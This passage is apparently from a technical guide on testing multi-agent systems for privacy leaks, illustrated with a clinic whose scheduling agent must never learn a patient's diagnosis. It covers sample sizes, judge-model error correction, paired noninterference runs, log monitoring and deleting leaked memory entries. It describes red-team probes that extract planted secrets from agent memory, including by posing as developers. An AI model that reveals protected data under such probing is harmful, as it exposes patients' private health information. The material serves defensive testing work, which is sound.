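Suppose they run 80 test visits, and the diagnosis never reaches the scheduling agent. The 95 percent Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit such a result. With no leaks in n trials, its upper limit is

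1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

After 80 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent. It takes 381 clean trials to bring that limit below 1 percent.

A one-sided test needs fewer trials. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 299. A claim of "under 1 percent" therefore needs at least about 300 clean trials. Even a 1 percent rate may be too high, because at 40 visits a day it would expose a diagnosis every two or three days.

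Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the clinic's real visits, so running three hundred copies of one test visit isn't enough. A clean result on one path doesn't mean that another path is clean, or even that a second test of the same path will find it clean. The two tests of MemClaw's search, for example, gave conflicting results.

Testing a sample of requests is least likely to find leaks that only a few requests trigger. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed all the revealing prompts in about 41 percent of those cases. If only one of the 4,096 prompts reveals the secret, a sample of that size misses it 94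 percent of the time.

Feng and Stiller also prove that checking a leak somebody has found is easy, but proving that no prompt causes a leak is, in general, computationally intractable under standard assumptions. This is a good reason to leave permission decisions to a small gate that developers can test completely.

### What markers miss

A marker search finds only text that an agent copies exactly. If the clinical agent turns "low mood" into "she has been feeling down", the search finds nothing. In the benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, where most leaks were paraphrases, unique markers accounted for only 8 percent of the detected leaks, and recognisable formats such as card numbers for another 10 percent. (When several methods could detect a leak, the simplest one got the credit.)

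The developers can make paraphrases easier to spot by planting unusual facts as well as unusual words. A test patient who fears lifts will probably still fear lifts after a summary. They will still need a judge, a language model that compares meanings, and the judge will make mistakes. On 1,000 test segments, El Yagoubi and colleagues' judge flagged 4.8 percent of the clean ones and missed 7.4 percent of the leaks. If the true leak rate is p, such a judge reports

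observed = p × (1 − 0.074) + (1 − p) × 0.048

In a system with no leaks, it reports 4.8 percent. Solving for p gives

p = (observed − 0.048) / 0.878

An observed rate of 10 percent therefore corresponds to a true rate of about 5.9 percent. At that rate, nearly half of the flagged segments are harmless, so someone should read them before the clinic acts.

The judge's error rates apply to single segments, not whole runs. If a run has ten clean segments and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39 percent. A clinic that counted flagged runs instead of flagged segments could therefore measure a high leakage rate even if nothing had leaked.

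The judge's error rates may also differ at the clinic. The leaks it missed were typically paraphrased medical facts, which will be common there. If the false-positive rate at the clinic were 5.8 percent, an observed leak rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of 4.8 percent, not 5.9. The developers should have a person label a few hundred of the clinic's own segments and calculate the correction from those.

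A judge can't flag a leak that isn't in the text. Suppose the scheduling agent somehow has Ana's diagnosis and offers her only times when the mental health nurse is in. None of its messages mentions depression, but the times it offers reveal the diagnosis. To detect this, a tester has to compare what the agent did with what it would have done if Ana had a different diagnosis.

### Changing only the secret

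Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a suitable standard, called noninterference, in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. In the clinic, this means that if only Ana's secret changes, what Ben's agents see must stay the same.

Let M₁ and M₂ be two versions of the store that are identical except for Ana's diagnosis. Let V(M, r) be everything Ben's agents receive when they make the series of requests r. Noninterference requires, for every r,

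V(M₁, r) = V(M₂, r)

A single run cannot show a violation. If Ben's agent offers him Tuesday at nine, nothing in that run indicates whether Ana's diagnosis influenced the offer. Testers can detect that influence by comparing two runs that differ only in the diagnosis. The comparison covers paraphrase, inference and behaviour, so testers don't have to list the forms a leak might take. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) places noninterference in a family of privacy definitions, including differential privacy, that all compare outputs when only a secret differs.

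Taken literally, the rule forbids too much, because Ana's appointment is also private but has to affect which slots Ben can have. *AgentSecBench* (2026) therefore defines a version for agents "with permitted leakage". The developers use the same values in both runs for everything that the specification allows to flow. To test Ben's agents, they change Ana's diagnosis but not her appointment. To test the scheduling agent when it books for Ana, they choose two diagnoses that both lead to a 45-minute visit.

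Language models complicate the comparison because the same request can produce different text each time. The rule then has to apply to probabilities. For every possible result v,

Pr[V(M₁, r) = v] = Pr[V(M₂, r) = v]

Full sentences vary too much to compare in this way, so the developers should compare the agent's decisions, such as which slot it offers, which tool it calls or whether it refuses.

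Testers can remove some of the randomness by fixing the model's settings and the random seed. Bounite and Iklassov show that they also have to fix details that seem irrelevant. In one benchmark, runs with the same seed for the Python interpreter were identical, but a different seed changed up to 17 percent of an agent's verdicts because it changed the order in which the agent saw its tools. Reordering the same evidence changed the decisions of six of seven models that approve or block actions, in 17 to 91 percent of cases.

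Both runs in a pair should therefore use the same seed, tool order and entry order. Otherwise the developers may attribute a difference to Ana's diagnosis when it came from a shuffled list. They should change the seed and the two orders from one pair to the next, because a leak may appear only under some of these settings.

Where the outputs still vary, the developers can run each version twice with nothing changed and measure how often the two runs disagree. Bounite and Iklassov call this the floor. If changing the diagnosis produces clearly more disagreement than the floor, the system leaks. The converse doesn't hold. Suppose the agent offers Ben nine o'clock in 50 percent of runs when Ana has depression and in 60 percent when she has asthma. Two runs with depression disagree about this offer half the time, and so do one run with each diagnosis:

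0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

To find such a leak, the developers have to compare how often each offer occurs over many runs. They need about 390 runs with each diagnosis to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 50 percent rate and a 60 percent rate. A real clinic could do that many runs for a few sensitive fields but probably not for every pair of agents.

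Testing with two values of the secret may not be enough. *AgentTell* (2026), which studies web-browsing agents, runs each task with several candidate secrets and also with none. An agent may favour one page regardless of the secret, and the runs without a secret show how often it picks that page.

A difference between paired runs can also come from how the test was set up. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared 244 pairs of multi-agent runs that differed only in a protected value, which was never stated openly. A classifier tried to tell the two versions apart using 33 features of the agents' behaviour. At one of the horizons tested, it was right 56.6 percent of the time, significantly more often than with shuffled labels. The paper traces this signal to how the runs were assembled, not to the secret.

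### What to watch in operation

Tests cover the system only as it was when they were run, so the clinic also has to monitor the decision log. A sudden rise in refused flows may mean that someone is manipulating an agent, or that staff have started using the agents for a task the document doesn't cover. One refusal means little, but an agent that requests the same diagnosis in five different ways needs attention.

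Staff should also review the first read by any new principal, or by a known agent for a new purpose. The read may be legitimate, but it may also be the first sign that somebody has changed a permission without updating the document.

Entries without provenance are more serious. The gate fills in the writer and sources of every entry, so an entry that lacks them bypassed the gate. The test patients can stay in the store, with an alert on any read of their records outside a test, since nobody has a reason to read them then.

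The log contains no values, so somebody has to review a sample of the messages to find permitted ones that carried too much information.

### The repair

Suppose a developer lets the visit-length field accept comments, and the clinical agent writes "45 minutes, depression" for Ana. The scheduling agent reads this, copies it to the booking tool and puts it in a text message confirming her visit. The message goes to her old number, which now belongs to someone else. A staff member notices the comment the next morning.

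1. Stop the reads. The gate blocks the entry for every agent, and the developers end each session that has already read it.
2. Change any credentials the entry exposed. If it had contained the password for the insurer's claims portal, somebody could use that password while the rest of the work went on.
3. Follow the provenance forward from the entry to everything made from it. Here that means the scheduling agent's session file, the note in the booking tool and the text message.
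4. Remove each derived item, or rebuild it from clean sources. The visit length becomes "45", and the software writes the booking again from that.
5. Amend the specification. The field goes back to accepting only a number, and the developers add a test that tries to write a comment there.

Ending the sessions is necessary because an agent keeps using what is already in its context. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting the stored record changed nothing, because the item survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. Replaying the work from a clean state removed it. Recomputing only the affected parts worked as well and involved about a ninth as much text. The clinic's sessions are short, so restarting them is simpler.

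Step 3 traces in the opposite direction from the MemClaw provenance test, starting at the bad entry and finding the entries derived from it. Since each entry lists only its direct sources, the software has to search for entries that list the bad one as a source, then for entries that list those, until it finds no more. The decision log shows which agents read any of these entries.

### Does deleting an entry delete its copies?

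Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes, each presented as the user's private session token, in long chat histories. The memory kept the user's own words, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary of each session. They then deleted the codes in different ways and tried to recover them by asking the agent directly, asking what it remembered about the user and posing as developers.

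The table shows the share of codes that were still recoverable from the worst-affected part of the memory. It covers Gemma 3 12B with all three kinds of memory and GPT-4o mini with two.

| Deletion mode | Gemma, user's words | Gemma, key facts | Gemma, one sentence | GPT-4o mini, user's words | GPT-4o mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 21% | 19% | 70% | 20% |
| Original text only | 0% | 21% | 19% | 0% | 22% |
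| Original text, then new summaries from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every copy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A "redacted" mark in place of every copy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the memory held summaries, deleting only the original text was no better than deleting nothing. Any method that also changed the summaries removed the codes, so a clinic can choose whichever of these methods is most convenient. Writing new summaries has the advantage of keeping the rest of the information.

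The 20 percent figure probably understates the problem for medical facts. Summarization had removed most of the codes before any deletion, because a random string isn't worth remembering. A fact like "Ana has depression" is much more likely to survive summarization. The deletion test also used only 50 chat histories, so if each history counts as one trial, the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent even when the test found zero. Chen and colleagues searched only for exact copies and did not test caches or embeddings, so the zero results don't rule out a surviving paraphrase or a copy in a search index.

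Asking the agent to forget is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested such requests in ordinary language. A system that can remove only the notes its search returns misses the rest. The memory system A-MEM could overwrite notes but not delete them, so requests to replace a fact usually worked, but most of the facts that users asked it to delete remained. According to *Always-On Agents*, many designs only lower the priority of old memories, and the right query can still retrieve them. When Ana asks the intake agent to delete something, the agent should pass the request to the gate, and ordinary software should carry it out.

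### Finding everything that an entry influenced

The clinic has to find the copies before it can delete them. A text search finds exact copies but not a summary that rephrases the entry. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proposes a cautious rule that counts everything in the writer's context at the time of writing as a source of the new entry. The rule therefore records a link whenever one entry might have influenced another.

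They planted 35 secrets in long conversations, had a small language model write summaries and facts from those conversations, and then deleted the 35 messages that contained the secrets. The table shows how many secrets an attacker with all the files and current keys could still identify, at least by topic.

| Method | Secrets recovered | Items erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
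| A separate encryption key for each item, destroyed on deletion | 22 | 35 |
| Also erase items whose three most similar sources include the message | 3 | 56 |
| Also erase every item whose writer saw the message, directly or through other items | 0 | 526 |

Ordinary deletion failed completely because the deleted rows were still in unused parts of the database file. Ameur and colleagues also found that the memory product mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into its own history table. Encryption solved the storage problem but left the model's copies readable. Guessing the sources by similarity nearly worked but missed secrets that the model had included in summaries.

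The cautious rule erases a lot. If users delete a random share p of all messages, an entry whose writer saw f of them survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

When 1 percent of messages are deleted, an entry made from four messages survives 96 percent of the time, and one made from a hundred survives 37 percent. Measurements with a larger model fit this pattern. Deleting 1 percent of the messages erased 73.0 percent of the derived entries when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8 percent when it worked from four messages at a time.

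Lin and colleagues report that these losses made the agent's answers worse. Before the lost entries were rebuilt, the agent's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message windows. The shorter contexts gave better answers, and deletion did less damage to them.

The clinic's layout already keeps the damage small. If Ana's symptoms turn out to belong to another patient, the `made_from` entries lead to her diagnosis, visit length and procedure code, so the clinical agent has to redo those three fields. Under the cautious rule, one deletion from Ana's record would have erased the old nightly summaries for every patient.

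Removing entries from backups is harder. Ameur and colleagues' system, LinEra, calculates the encryption key of each derived entry from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes all its descendants unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them. The record of which entry came from which stays readable, so an outsider could still learn that a deleted entry existed and how many others depended on it.

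### Checking the repair

The developers should run the same probes before and after a deletion. A probe that couldn't find the entry beforehand can't show that the deletion worked. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides what can remain after a deletion into readable text, influence on later decisions, and material from which someone could reconstruct the item. Marker probes cover only readable text, so the clinic also needs a few paired runs that compare the repaired store with one that never held the entry.

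Testers should run a third round of probes after any restoration from a backup. Lin and colleagues require a restored store to apply every deletion and withdrawal of permission made after the backup. Without that step, restoring last week's copy to repair a database fault would bring back Ana's comment.

### What nobody can undo

Deleting an entry doesn't affect information that has already left the system. Ameur and colleagues note that no storage method can erase copies made before the deletion request or information that a separate source repeats. If Ana mentioned her depression again in a later message, deleting the earlier message leaves the later one in place. Lin and colleagues treat actions outside the memory as a separate problem, because restoring a store doesn't cancel a payment or recall an email.

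The clinic's staff can correct the booking tool, but they can't take back the text message. They can ask the stranger who received it to delete it, though the stranger will still know that Ana has depression. They can also tell Ana what happened and check whether the law requires them to report it. If the message had contained her insurance number, they could also ask the insurer to watch for false claims.
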